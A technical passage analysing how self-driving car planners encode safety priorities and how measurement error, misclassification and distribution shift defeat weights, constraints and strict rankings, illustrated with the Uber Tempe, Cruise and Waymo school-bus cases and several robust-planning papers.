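A designer can try to learn the priority from people's judgments instead of writing it down. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Ethical Decision Head* for crashes that braking cannot prevent. Their network receives 40 numbers describing the scene and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. It makes only one decision per scene, which is a much simpler task than continuous control.

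The group wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Two students without training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these judgments from

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the score it gives each outcome. The decision network then trained on a sum of 0.7 times this learned score and 0.3 times a basic safety reward. Mbrice and colleagues describe the safety part as "hard safety constraints", but a term with a weight of 0.3 in a sum is only a soft penalty.

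Success meant following a utilitarian rule, under which the right action is the one that injures the fewest pedestrians. The network trained with human feedback chose that action in 42.5% of test scenarios. When it was trained on the rule's own reward instead, the rate peaked at 90.3%. Another version reliably learned a supposedly Kantian rule, but that rule always required staying on course, so the result only confirmed that the software worked.

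Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the network faithfully learned the raters' preference for self-sacrifice and inaction over actively redirecting harm, but their data suggest another cause for its behaviour. The network trained on feedback often swerved right but never left, even though swerving left was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios. A reluctance to redirect harm would discourage swerves in both directions equally. Their training plot also shows the learned score levelling off while true performance keeps falling, which they attribute in the caption to a reward model that had overfitted to noise in the raters' answers. That would be an ordinary case of a strong optimizer exploiting a poor estimate.

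The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had only two raters and no published measure of their agreement. The two percentages may not be comparable either, since one is the result after 2 million steps and the other is the best value reached during training. The experiment still shows a risk of encoding a priority only as a network fitted to a few people's answers. Nobody can read the network and notice that it never favours turning left, as they could with a hand-written formula.

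### Gradual failure, abrupt failure and displaced pressure

The formulations respond differently to the same underestimate. In the earlier example, the pass has a true risk of 2% but an estimated risk of 0.75%. If a weighted planner adds 2 cost units per percentage point of risk, it should pass only to save more than 4 units of delay, but with this estimate it will pass to save more than 1.5. The error weakens the priority without removing it, and a larger error would weaken it further. Squared penalties on a violation also give way gradually, while linear penalties give way all at once.

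A limit on probability fails abruptly. If the limit is 1%, the planner must reject a pass estimated at 1.01% however long the delay, but may make one estimated at 0.99% to save a tenth of a second. If its search finds one trajectory whose probability is badly underestimated, the limit gives no protection during that pass. Adding a cost for risk below the limit, as the Munich planner does, makes the loss of protection less abrupt.

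A strict order copes well with random errors but badly with systematic ones. If the top tier minimizes risk and the estimates are merely noisy, the planner wastes time on differences that are not real, but it seldom puts anyone in much more danger. But if the top-tier formula contains a loophole, no lower tier can stop the planner from exploiting it. A planner that ranked the gap to a cyclist first, without a threshold such as 1.5 m, and driving on the correct side of the road second would cross into oncoming traffic to gain an extra millimetre. With weights, it would cross only if the gain exceeded the penalty for the wrong lane.

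An optimizer has to satisfy a hard constraint only as written, so the constraint's effect depends on how it is defined. Zhu and colleagues recalculated the scores of their 42 wrong-way trajectories with driving direction included. Giving direction a weight of 2 lowered the scores by 0.157 on average, and a weight of 5 lowered them by 0.278. Treating direction as a factor that can reduce the whole score to zero lowered them by 0.797. NAVSIM's second version uses such a factor, and when TOAD searched for high scores under that version, its compliance rose slightly. But the factor gives full marks to any car that covers less than 2 m against the traffic within one second, so a planner could satisfy it while driving in the wrong lane at walking pace.

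## What sensor error does to each formulation

A formula without loopholes can still put people at risk, because the planner applies it to sensor measurements, which can be wrong. Sensors can report the wrong position or speed, or put an object in the wrong class, for example by labelling a cyclist as a traffic sign. They can also miss an object or report a *phantom*, an object that does not exist or is not in the car's path. Engineers can cover a position error by adding extra distance if they know how large the error is. The other errors are harder to cover because they can remove a rule from the planning problem or add one that doesn't belong there.

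### When the position is wrong

When a vehicle passes with no extra room beyond a hard limit of 1.5 m on the measured gap, the true gap is less than 1.5 m about half the time. The same is true of a strict priority. Better sensors make these violations smaller but no less frequent. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the average shortfall is 12 cm, counting passes with no violation as zero.

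Noise can also make the problem infeasible from one planning cycle to the next. Suppose the car is beside the cyclist at a measured 1.50 m, and the next measurement is 1.46 m. The car cannot move sideways instantly, so no trajectory meets the constraint, although neither the car nor the cyclist has done anything unexpected. Recursive feasibility does not prevent this, because the new measurement has tightened the constraint.

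A weighted planner that penalizes the measured shortfall has the same problem, since a large enough linear penalty also leads it to exactly 1.5 m. It does better if it averages the penalty over all the places where the cyclist might be. Suppose each further metre of room costs 4 units of delay, beyond 1.5 m as well as below it, and each metre of actual shortfall costs W units. Moving out by 1 cm then costs 0.04 units for certain, and saves 0.01 · W units if the gap is too small. The planner stops moving out when

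P(gap below 1.5 m) = 4 / W

With W = 80, the probability is 5% and the planned gap is 1.99 m, the same as under a 5% chance constraint. In heavier traffic, where each metre of room carries a penalty of 12 units, the same weight gives a probability of 15%, while the chance constraint keeps it at 5%.

Both margins depend on the standard deviation that the engineers assumed. It might really be 0.6 m, for instance because they overlooked an error of 0.26 m/s in the cyclist's sideways speed, which adds about half a metre of uncertainty over two seconds. The limits then permit far more than they should:

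| Intended limit | Planned gap | Actual probability at 0.6 m | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.99 m | 21% | 4 |
| 1% | 2.20 m | 12% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 2.43 m | 6% | 61 |

The strictest limit has the largest relative error because it depends on the rarest measurements. It still protects the cyclist best, but a regulator who trusted the 0.1% figure would be wrong by a factor of about 60. To restore that figure, the car would need to plan a gap of 3.35 m. In the 3.5 m lane of the earlier example, that gap would put the whole car on the wrong side of the double line.

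In a strict order, an error of a few centimetres can decide the choice. Suppose a car can no longer stop and must pass a traffic island either on the left, with a shortfall of 30 cm to a pedestrian, or on the right, with a shortfall of 31 cm to a cyclist. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 cm, the planner ranks the two options wrongly 36% of the time. If the errors are also independent from cycle to cycle, a planner that replans ten times a second switches sides more than four times a second, and the car may hit the island.

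Most trackers smooth their measurements, which makes such flips rarer. The order also doesn't change if both trajectories pass the same cyclist on the same side, because a position error then changes both shortfalls equally. A weighted planner hardly has this problem. At 10 units per metre, the extra centimetre adds a penalty of 0.1 units, so a one-unit difference in delay would nearly always determine the choice.

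### When the class is wrong

Any priority that depends on what an object is is subject to errors in the software that classifies objects. If the classifier labels a cyclist as a car, the Munich planner uses the harm coefficients for people inside vehicles and underestimates the harm of hitting the cyclist, even if every weight in its formula is correct.

A position error can have a similar effect on the planner's responsibility term. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner calculates the area each road user can physically and legally reach, and may assign a road user responsibility for a collision outside it. If the sensors place a cyclist slightly too far left, the planner could therefore treat the cyclist as a rule-breaker and give their risk less weight.

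Classifiers usually give each class a probability, but a planner may use only the likeliest class. Suppose a car cannot stop in time and must hit either an empty parked car or an unidentified shape, which the classifier rates as 45% likely to be a cyclist and 55% likely to be a cardboard box. Gerdes and Thornton's rules put avoiding people first, vehicles second and other objects third. If the planner ranks the shape by its likeliest class, it treats the shape as a box and hits it, despite the 45% chance that it is a cyclist.

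Weighting by class probability avoids this. With costs of 1,000 for hitting a cyclist, 100 for a vehicle and 10 for a box, the shape costs

0.45 × 1,000 + 0.55 × 10 = 455.5

and the planner chooses the parked car. It would do so whenever the probability of a cyclist exceeded about 9%. The weighted cost also changes smoothly. When the probability falls from 51% to 49%, the cost drops by about 20 units, whereas the ranking by likeliest class turns upside down.

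This requires an exchange rate between cyclists and cars, which the ranking was meant to avoid. A designer could keep a strict order by putting the probability of hitting a person in the top tier. But classifiers seldom give any class a probability of exactly zero, so the car would hit an occupied vehicle hard enough to dent it rather than touch a detected object with a 0.1% chance of being a cyclist. This is zero tolerance again, so the designer needs to set a threshold below which the probability is ignored.

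Chance constraints already have a threshold, but it can put a cyclist at risk. Suppose the planner allows at most a 5% probability that an object both is a cyclist and gets less than 1.5 m of clearance. An object with a 4% probability of being a cyclist meets that limit at any distance, so the constraint doesn't protect it.

Weighting also requires *calibrated* probabilities, which means that about 30% of the shapes rated 30% likely to be cyclists really are cyclists. If the classifier rates such shapes only 5% likely, hitting the shape in the example has an expected cost of 59.5, and the car hits it. A simpler safeguard is to protect every unidentified object as if it were a person. The car's response then no longer depends on the object's class, but the car also slows down for bins and plastic bags.

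### When an object is missing or does not exist

If the sensors miss a cyclist, all four formulations fail in the same way. The cost function has no term for the cyclist, no constraint or tier covers them, and the calculated probability of harming them is zero, so a stricter priority cannot help. Suppose the detector misses 0.2% of cyclists and the car passes half of those too closely. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so with a limit of 0.1%, the actual risk is about 0.2%. Tightening the limit to 0.01% still leaves a risk of 0.11%.

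Phantoms have the opposite effect. A weighted planner brakes for a phantom only as hard as its exchange rates justify, while a hard constraint or a strict order makes the car brake as hard as necessary to avoid it, regardless of the risk to the passengers or a driver close behind. Ford recalled some cars for an error of this kind. According to Justia's *FORD ESCAPE 2023*, a misaligned radar could mistake an overhead object for one in the car's path, and the cruise control could then slow or stop the car unexpectedly.

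Engineers can reduce phantom detections by requiring more evidence before the planner reacts, but the car will then react later to real people, or not at all. An absolute priority in the planner makes each phantom more disruptive, which gives engineers more reason to require more evidence. They then make the trade-off between safety and smooth driving in the detection software, where people may not recognize it as a moral choice.

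### Tempe, March 2018

A test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, partly because of such a choice. The NTSB, the United States agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 107 m away and travelling at 71 km/h. It never classified her as a pedestrian:

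| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

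Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. With no record of her movement across the road, it predicted her path from what an object of the new class would normally do. The software also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The sensors kept detecting her, but the classification errors made her predicted path wrong. Encoding priorities differently, whether as weights, constraints or ranks, would not have corrected that prediction.

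The system's priorities are clearer in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but the operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. It could not, so the car began to slow gradually and hit the woman at 63 km/h.

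For one second, the design in effect ranked avoiding needless braking above protecting people. It also gave no value to making an impact slower. The NTSB concluded that ruling out braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risks of testing on public roads.

Braking promptly would have helped little, because the system also limited how fast deceleration could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed only to about 55 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the car would have slowed to below 40 km/h.

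Uber also stopped discarding earlier positions and removed the one-second delay. In the company's simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and avoided the crash. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent. Beyond the software, the NTSB criticized Uber's safety culture and its oversight of operators, and found that an attentive driver would have had time to stop.

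### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the events from investigations Cruise commissioned from a law firm and an engineering consultancy. The Cruise car hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

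The software had classified the impact as coming from the side, although the woman was in front of the car. Parts of the car blocked its lidar (laser distance sensors) from detecting most of her just before the impact, so her last tracked position was wrong. This mattered because, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise also reported that a map error contributed, because the software failed to recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane.

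Before the impact, the car had lost reliable track of the woman but still braked, because the software presumed that an unidentified obstacle might be a vulnerable road user. This response did not require the software to classify her correctly, but braking half a second earlier would have avoided the collision. After the impact, a wrong label was enough to make the software move the car, even though a camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout.

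Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath. A brief wait for remote staff would usually be enough. The stopped car would block a lane, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged designs that move the car sooner.

The crash shows that one wrong label can switch a car from a cautious response to a dangerous one. It is not evidence for either weights or ranks, because neither Koopman's reconstruction nor the recall filing describes the planner's cost function. Koopman advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 16 to 160 million km. It changed the software so that the car would have stayed where it was.

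### Barrier functions with a margin for error

For position errors, engineers can build a margin into the safety filter. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from the ordinary condition on the command u but apply it to the estimated state x̂. They then subtract the worst effect that a measurement error could have:

ḣ(x̂, u) − (A + B · |u|) · q ≥ −α · h(x̂)

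Here q is the largest possible error. A measures how fast the terms that do not involve the command can change with the state, and B measures how fast the command's effect can change with the state. If the sensors are perfect, q is zero and the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

In the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h was the distance left over after braking. If only the measured distance is uncertain, the new condition amounts to subtracting q from it:

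a ≤ b · (α · (h − q) / v − 1)

At 12 m/s and 20 m from the obstacle, with the same settings as before, the car had to brake at 2 m/s² or more. An error bound of 1 m raises this minimum to 2.5 m/s², and the car has to brake fully at 13 m from the obstacle instead of 12 m.

Cosner and colleagues tested the method on a Segway that drove at 1 m/s towards a boundary and estimated its position with a camera. They set q to 0.4 m after comparing the camera with a motion-capture system. With an ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the boundary even though its estimated position stayed inside. With the added margin, both the actual and estimated positions stayed inside.

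The filter becomes more cautious as q grows and may need a slack variable to remain feasible, which brings back a penalty weight. If the errors are normally distributed, each choice of q corresponds to a risk threshold. The method does not protect against obstacles the camera misses.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada point out in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) that a measurement-robust function may not exist even where an ordinary barrier function does. Their alternative, which does not require q in advance, adds γ₁ · y + γ₂ · y² to the right-hand side of the ordinary condition, where y is how strongly the command affects h. An error in the estimated state causes an error in the command. The system stays in the original safe set for command errors of up to γ₁, and larger errors may take it outside, but only by a limited amount. With γ₁ = 1, γ₂ = 0.5 and α = 1, a command error of 2 m/s²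 can bring h no lower than −0.5 m.

This gradual loss of protection is better than a guarantee that ends at q. But Nanayakkara and colleagues' guarantee that such a function exists requires unlimited commands, and a car's brakes have limits. Half a metre may also be all the room the cyclist has left.

A third approach sets the margin from recorded errors. *Conformal prediction* takes a sample of past errors and picks an interval wide enough to contain a chosen share of new ones, such as 95%, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines such intervals with barrier functions and model predictive control. Its intervals vary with the state, so the controller can use a narrow margin where measurements are good and a wide one where they are poor. Using recorded errors would correct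 for a standard deviation wrongly put at 0.3 m, if those errors resemble the ones the car will meet.

### Planning for several possibilities

Wider margins do not help much if the car could be facing either of two quite different situations, such as a cyclist or a traffic sign. The planner can pick the more likely one or plan for both. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the first option with another driver who may cut in. Their planner plans for only one outcome once its probability exceeds 95%, and they stress that this is safe only if the probabilities are reliable.

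In the San Francisco crash, a planner that gave a side impact a probability of 96% and then treated it as certain would pull over. A planner that kept both possibilities open would compare a 4% chance of dragging someone with a few minutes of blocked traffic, and would wait under almost any reasonable weights. If there were an unidentified shape at the roadside, it would drive the first second so that it could still leave a gap of 1.5 m, then choose a path once the camera had a better view.

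Planning for several possible futures loses time, because the car has to slow down early for many shapes that turn out to be signs. It also takes more computation, since ten objects with two possible classes each give 1,024 combinations. The planner covers only the futures on its list, so in Tempe this approach would have helped only if one of them had included a person crossing the road.

### Tolerances against flipping

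A designer can stop a strict order from flipping by making the planner keep its current plan unless another is better by a set amount. In the traffic island example, a tolerance of 10 cm would make flips very rare, because the difference between the two measured shortfalls has a standard deviation of only 2.8 cm. The car might then keep a plan that leaves someone up to 10 cm less room, a small priority reversal that the designer has knowingly accepted. Measuring the tolerance from the current plan also makes the result depend on which plan came first, a milder form of the problem that causes the tolerance circle. Fixed bins avoid this dependence, but noise can still flip the choice at the edge of a bin.

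With errors of 30 cm, the tolerance would have to exceed a metre to have the same effect. The largest shortfall in the cyclist scene is one metre, so the top tier would hardly ever change the car's plan. Averaging nine independent measurements would reduce the error to 10 cm, but at ten measurements a second this takes about 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels about 9 m. Averaging also does not reduce constant errors, such as those from a misaligned sensor.

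## What changes when the world differs from the design data

A planner with perfect sensors can still choose badly if the traffic, the roads or the law differ from what its engineers prepared it for. Drivers in a new city may leave shorter gaps than those in the training data. E-scooters may appear where the data contained only bicycles. Rain, worn tyres or a heavy load can lengthen the braking distance, and roadworks move the lanes. Legal limits can also change with location. In Germany, the minimum distance for passing a cyclist is 1.5 m in built-up areas and 2 m outside them.

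Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued two recalls in 2026 over unusual road conditions. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software could let a car slow down but still drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. According to a second notice, cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed.

### Fitted numbers and fixed ranks

How much a shift matters depends on which parts of a planner came from data:

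| Part | Usual origin | Effect of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Test drives or surveys | The same weights produce different driving |
| Harm model | Crash records | It may misjudge injuries to new kinds of road user |
| Predicted movements | Recorded traffic | The planner expects the old behaviour |
| Safety margins | Past errors | They may be too small or needlessly large |
| Learned policy | Training scenes and a reward | All of its behaviour may change |
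| Order of the tiers | A moral or legal decision | None |

In the Munich planner's harm model, the equation for the change in velocity holds everywhere because it comes from physics. But the injury coefficients were fitted to United States crash records and may be too low for a city with many elderly pedestrians.

Nearly everything in a learned policy depends on data. EthicAR, the agent trained under a risk limit in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, uses a neural network to predict where other vehicles will go. To save time, it first checks whether a road user's most likely path overlaps with the car's, and calculates the risk in detail only if it does. Where road users often depart from their most likely path, this check could miss some who are in danger.

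A policy trained to meet a limit on average risk may also exceed it when the mix of scenes differs from training. Suppose a policy causes an average cost of 0.05 in scenes without cyclists and 0.9 in scenes with them. If a fifth of the training scenes contain cyclists, the overall average is 0.22, which meets a limit of 0.25. In a city where three-fifths of the scenes contain cyclists, the same policy averages 0.56.

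### When a saving outgrows its weight

With a linear penalty, a weighted planner gives the cyclist the full 1.5 m as long as the weight exceeds the delay cost saved per metre of clearance given up. Suppose this saving averaged 4 units in the tuning scenes, with a standard deviation of 1, and the engineers chose a weight of 7. If the savings follow a bell curve, they exceed the weight in only about one scene in 740. The planner then moves to a city with heavier traffic, where the saving averages 7 units with the same spread. With the same weight, it now puts saving time ahead of the cyclist's clearance in half of all passes. A weight can stop being high enough within a fraction of a second even on familiar roads, but here the engineers could see almost no sign of the problem in the tuning scenes.

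With a squared penalty of the same weight, the average shortfall grows more gradually, from about 29 cm to 50 cm. Capping the delay penalty gives firmer protection. If the total delay penalty cannot exceed 1.4 units and the shortfall penalty is 7 units per metre, the optimal shortfall is never more than 20 cm, however bad the traffic, as long as the car could also leave the full 1.5 m.

A strict order rules out this kind of reversal, but its measure of violation can become wrong. On a German country road, where the law requires a 2 m gap when overtaking a cyclist, a planner with a threshold of 1.5 m records no violation for any gap between 1.5 and 2 m. All these trajectories tie on the top tier, so the planner chooses the quickest, which may pass the cyclist half a metre too close. A weighted sum or a chance constraint with the same threshold would have the same fault.

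### Guarding against every nearby distribution

A chance constraint assumes a particular distribution of errors. A *distributionally robust* chance constraint requires the limit to hold for a whole set of them:

P_Q(gap below 1.5 m) ≤ ε for every distribution Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r

P is the distribution estimated from data, D measures the distance between two distributions, and r is the largest shift that the designer wants to guard against. Many planners use the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is 1 cm if every position error shifts by 1 cm in the same direction, and also if one error in a hundred shifts by a metre and the rest stay the same.

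Other planners guard against every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, an approach that *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) calls a moment ambiguity set. With the cyclist scene's standard deviation of 0.3 m, the planned gaps are:

| Limit on leaving less than 1.5 m | Bell curve only | Any distribution within 1 cm of it | Any distribution with the same mean and spread |
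|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.99 m | 2.31 m | 2.81 m |
| 1% | 2.20 m | 3.30 m | 4.48 m |
| 0.1% | 2.43 m | 12.5 m | 11.0 m |

The extra caution required is modest with a limit of 5% but excessive with a limit of 0.1%. An average shift of 1 cm can come from one error in a thousand moving by 10 m, which alone uses up the 0.1% limit. No ordinary road has room for the 12.5 m gap that this limit would require, so the car would wait behind every cyclist.

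A designer can instead assume that no single error moves by more than 1 cm. The margin then grows by exactly 1 cm, but the planner has no protection against rare large errors, which may be the main reason to worry about a shift. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* reduces the excess caution by collecting more samples. More samples help when the uncertainty comes from having too few, but not when they all come from the old conditions.

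Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *U-OBCA*, tested a distributionally robust planner for a motorized wheelchair. It represents the wheelchair and most obstacles by their actual outlines, whereas the rival methods simplify them to ellipses. These are the results from 100 simulated corridors with randomly placed obstacles:

| Planner | Success rate | Average time | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
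| Actual outlines, ignores uncertainty | 35% | 11.7 s | 4 cm |
| U-OBCA | 97% | 11.9 s | 17 cm |
| Four uncertainty-aware planners with ellipses | 82–84% | 12.9–13.6 s | 32–56 cm |

The times cover only successful runs, so the planner that ignores uncertainty may look faster partly because it succeeded only in the easier corridors. Wang and colleagues also drove a real wheelchair along a 2.5 m wide bicycle lane, past two parked vehicles, a pedestrian and a moving bicycle. Every method succeeded in all ten runs. U-OBCA took 32 seconds, compared with 40 to 42 for the others, and came within 30 cm of an obstacle, compared with about 70 cm for the others. It took 0.56 seconds on average to compute a plan, which would be slow for a car.

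These results show that guarding against uncertainty need not make a vehicle much slower. They provide little evidence about distribution shift, because the group measured the perception errors in the same setting as the real test. The group also set the radius r to 0.001 by hand. Wang and colleagues note that their assumption about the errors always holds if the radius is large enough, but a larger radius also requires more room.

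### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction takes its margins directly from recorded errors. The designer sorts K past prediction errors from smallest to largest and uses as the margin C the error at position

(K + 1) · (1 − δ), rounded up

where δ is the accepted share of misses. The guarantee is

P(new error ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

With 99 past errors and δ = 5%, C is the 95th smallest. If the new error arises under the same conditions, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than C. This argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Setting δ = 0.1% requires at least 999 past errors.

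The guarantee is an average over all new cases, so it can hold even when some groups face more risk than others. Suppose 90% of the errors concern cars and 10% concern cyclists. A margin that covers 99% of the errors for cars but only 59% of those for cyclists still meets the overall 95%. If a city has a higher proportion of cyclists than the data, overall coverage falls below 95%. Separate margins for cars and cyclists would solve both problems if the designer has enough data on cyclists.

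Exchangeability also fails if the car's caution changes how others behave. For example, more drivers may cut in if the car leaves longer gaps. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an *endogenous distribution shift*. Binny's method repeatedly adapts the controller to the new behaviour, and the paper gives conditions under which this process converges.

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the margin while the car is driving. In a rule that the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the planner replaces δ with a working value a(t) and updates it after each observation:

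a(t+1) = a(t) + g · (δ − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not, and g sets the speed of adjustment. With δ = 5% and g = 0.02, a miss lowers a from 5% to 3.1%, which widens the margin. Each success raises it by 0.1 percentage points, so 19 successes offset one miss. Adding up T updates gives

average miss rate = δ + (a(1) − a(T+1)) / (g · T)

The value of a cannot drift far above 1 or far below 0, where the margin becomes unlimited and misses stop. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero over time, and the average miss rate approaches 5% under any shift.

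Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues object in *When Environments Shift* (2026) that this rule guarantees safety only on average over time. A car could misjudge cyclists at the start of every rainstorm and still meet the guarantee by being cautious later. The rule also widens the margin only after a miss, and an unlimited margin is no use to a car that has to choose a path.

Their own method adds a correction to the conformal margin:

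C_robust = C + Δ(r)

where Δ(r) covers any shift up to a distance r. They take the largest error over all road users and all moments of a drive, after scaling, so that one margin covers the whole drive. A generative model supplies synthetic errors for the conditions that the car currently observes, which keeps r small. If the margin is valid and the planner finds a feasible plan at every step, the drive is free of collisions with probability at least 1 − δ.

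The group tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, whose sideways movement differed more and more from the original data over ten environments. The generative model learned from only five of these environments. When the car planned once at the start and followed that plan to the end, margins from the original data led to frequent safety violations, and synthetic data without the correction led to some. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions, even where the margins no longer covered the errors. Both versions with the correction reached the target of 90% coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments.

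The test favours the method because four of the five new environments lay between ones the model had learned from, so they were only mildly unfamiliar. The car could also observe the quantity that had shifted, the others' average sideways speed. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know r without some prior information about the new conditions. Planning took about 42 milliseconds without synthetic data and less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples. But the simulation moves in steps of an eighth of a second, so the slower plans would arrive too late for the next step.

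### Waymo and the school buses

A shift can also come from inside the car, when a software update changes the predictions the planner receives. Waymo describes such a case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

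Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. According to the filing, the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of other vehicles' way over staying still for a school bus. Engineers could have made this change in priorities with a weight, a hard constraint, a tier or a separate rule, so the case is not evidence for or against any of these. It does show that new predictions can disrupt a priority even if the feature that expresses it stays the same.

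Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School officials in Austin, Texas, cited at least three more incidents after the update, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

A later incident had a different immediate trigger. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students and asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

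In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The update therefore did not end the problem. Incidents may still have become less frequent, because almost a year has passed since the update was finished, compared with only about eight weeks between the first known event and that point. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, but there may have been incidents that police did not see.

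### Monitors and fallbacks

A planner cannot prepare for every shift, but a *runtime monitor* can detect some of them by comparing what happens on the road with what the planner predicted. Suppose a car's margins should cover 95% of prediction errors, and the monitor raises an alarm when the errors for four or more road users in a group of 20 exceed the margins. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent, the probability of a false alarm is 1.6%. If a shift has raised the share of errors that exceed the margins to 20%, the monitor detects it 59% of the time. A car that meets 1,000 road users a day would have a false alarm on most days, and reducing false alarms means missing more real shifts.

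After an alarm, the car switches to a *fallback*. In Zheng and colleagues' review, some fallbacks correct the planner's commands so the trip can continue, and others end the trip, usually by stopping the car. Both kinds respond only after the car has observed or reliably inferred a problem, unlike planners that prepare for several possible futures from the start.

One objection is that a fallback has its own priority order, which may differ from the planner's. Staying still is correct next to a school bus, but it can be dangerous in a freeway lane or in rising water. The Cruise car in San Francisco should have stayed still after its collision but pulled over instead. A planner may rank priorities carefully for normal driving and then, in the situations where they matter most, hand control to a manoeuvre that ignores them.

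One answer is to use the same priority order in the fallback, as Hajieghrary and colleagues do in their monitored planner, which falls back on a cascade over the same tiers. This helps when only the weights are wrong. But the cascade also measures violations in the same way, so it would still leave a cyclist 1.5 m of clearance on a road where the law requires 2 m.

A simple fixed manoeuvre depends less on fitted data, but somebody has to decide in advance where it is appropriate. In its interim remedies for the flooding and construction recalls, Waymo avoided part of this problem by tightening its weather limits and restricting freeway driving to keep cars away from the dangerous conditions. Passengers lose some service, but people near the cars face less risk, which fits a priority of safety over convenience. However, such limits work only for conditions that the operator can recognize before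 the car reaches them.

Asking a human moves the decision to someone who may have less information than the car. In the January incident, the car was right to stop, but one wrong answer cancelled the stop. A more cautious design could let a single remote assistant keep a car stopped, but require a second confirmation before the car passes a suspected school bus. This would add some delay when the first answer was correct, but it would put the children's safety first in the fallback too.
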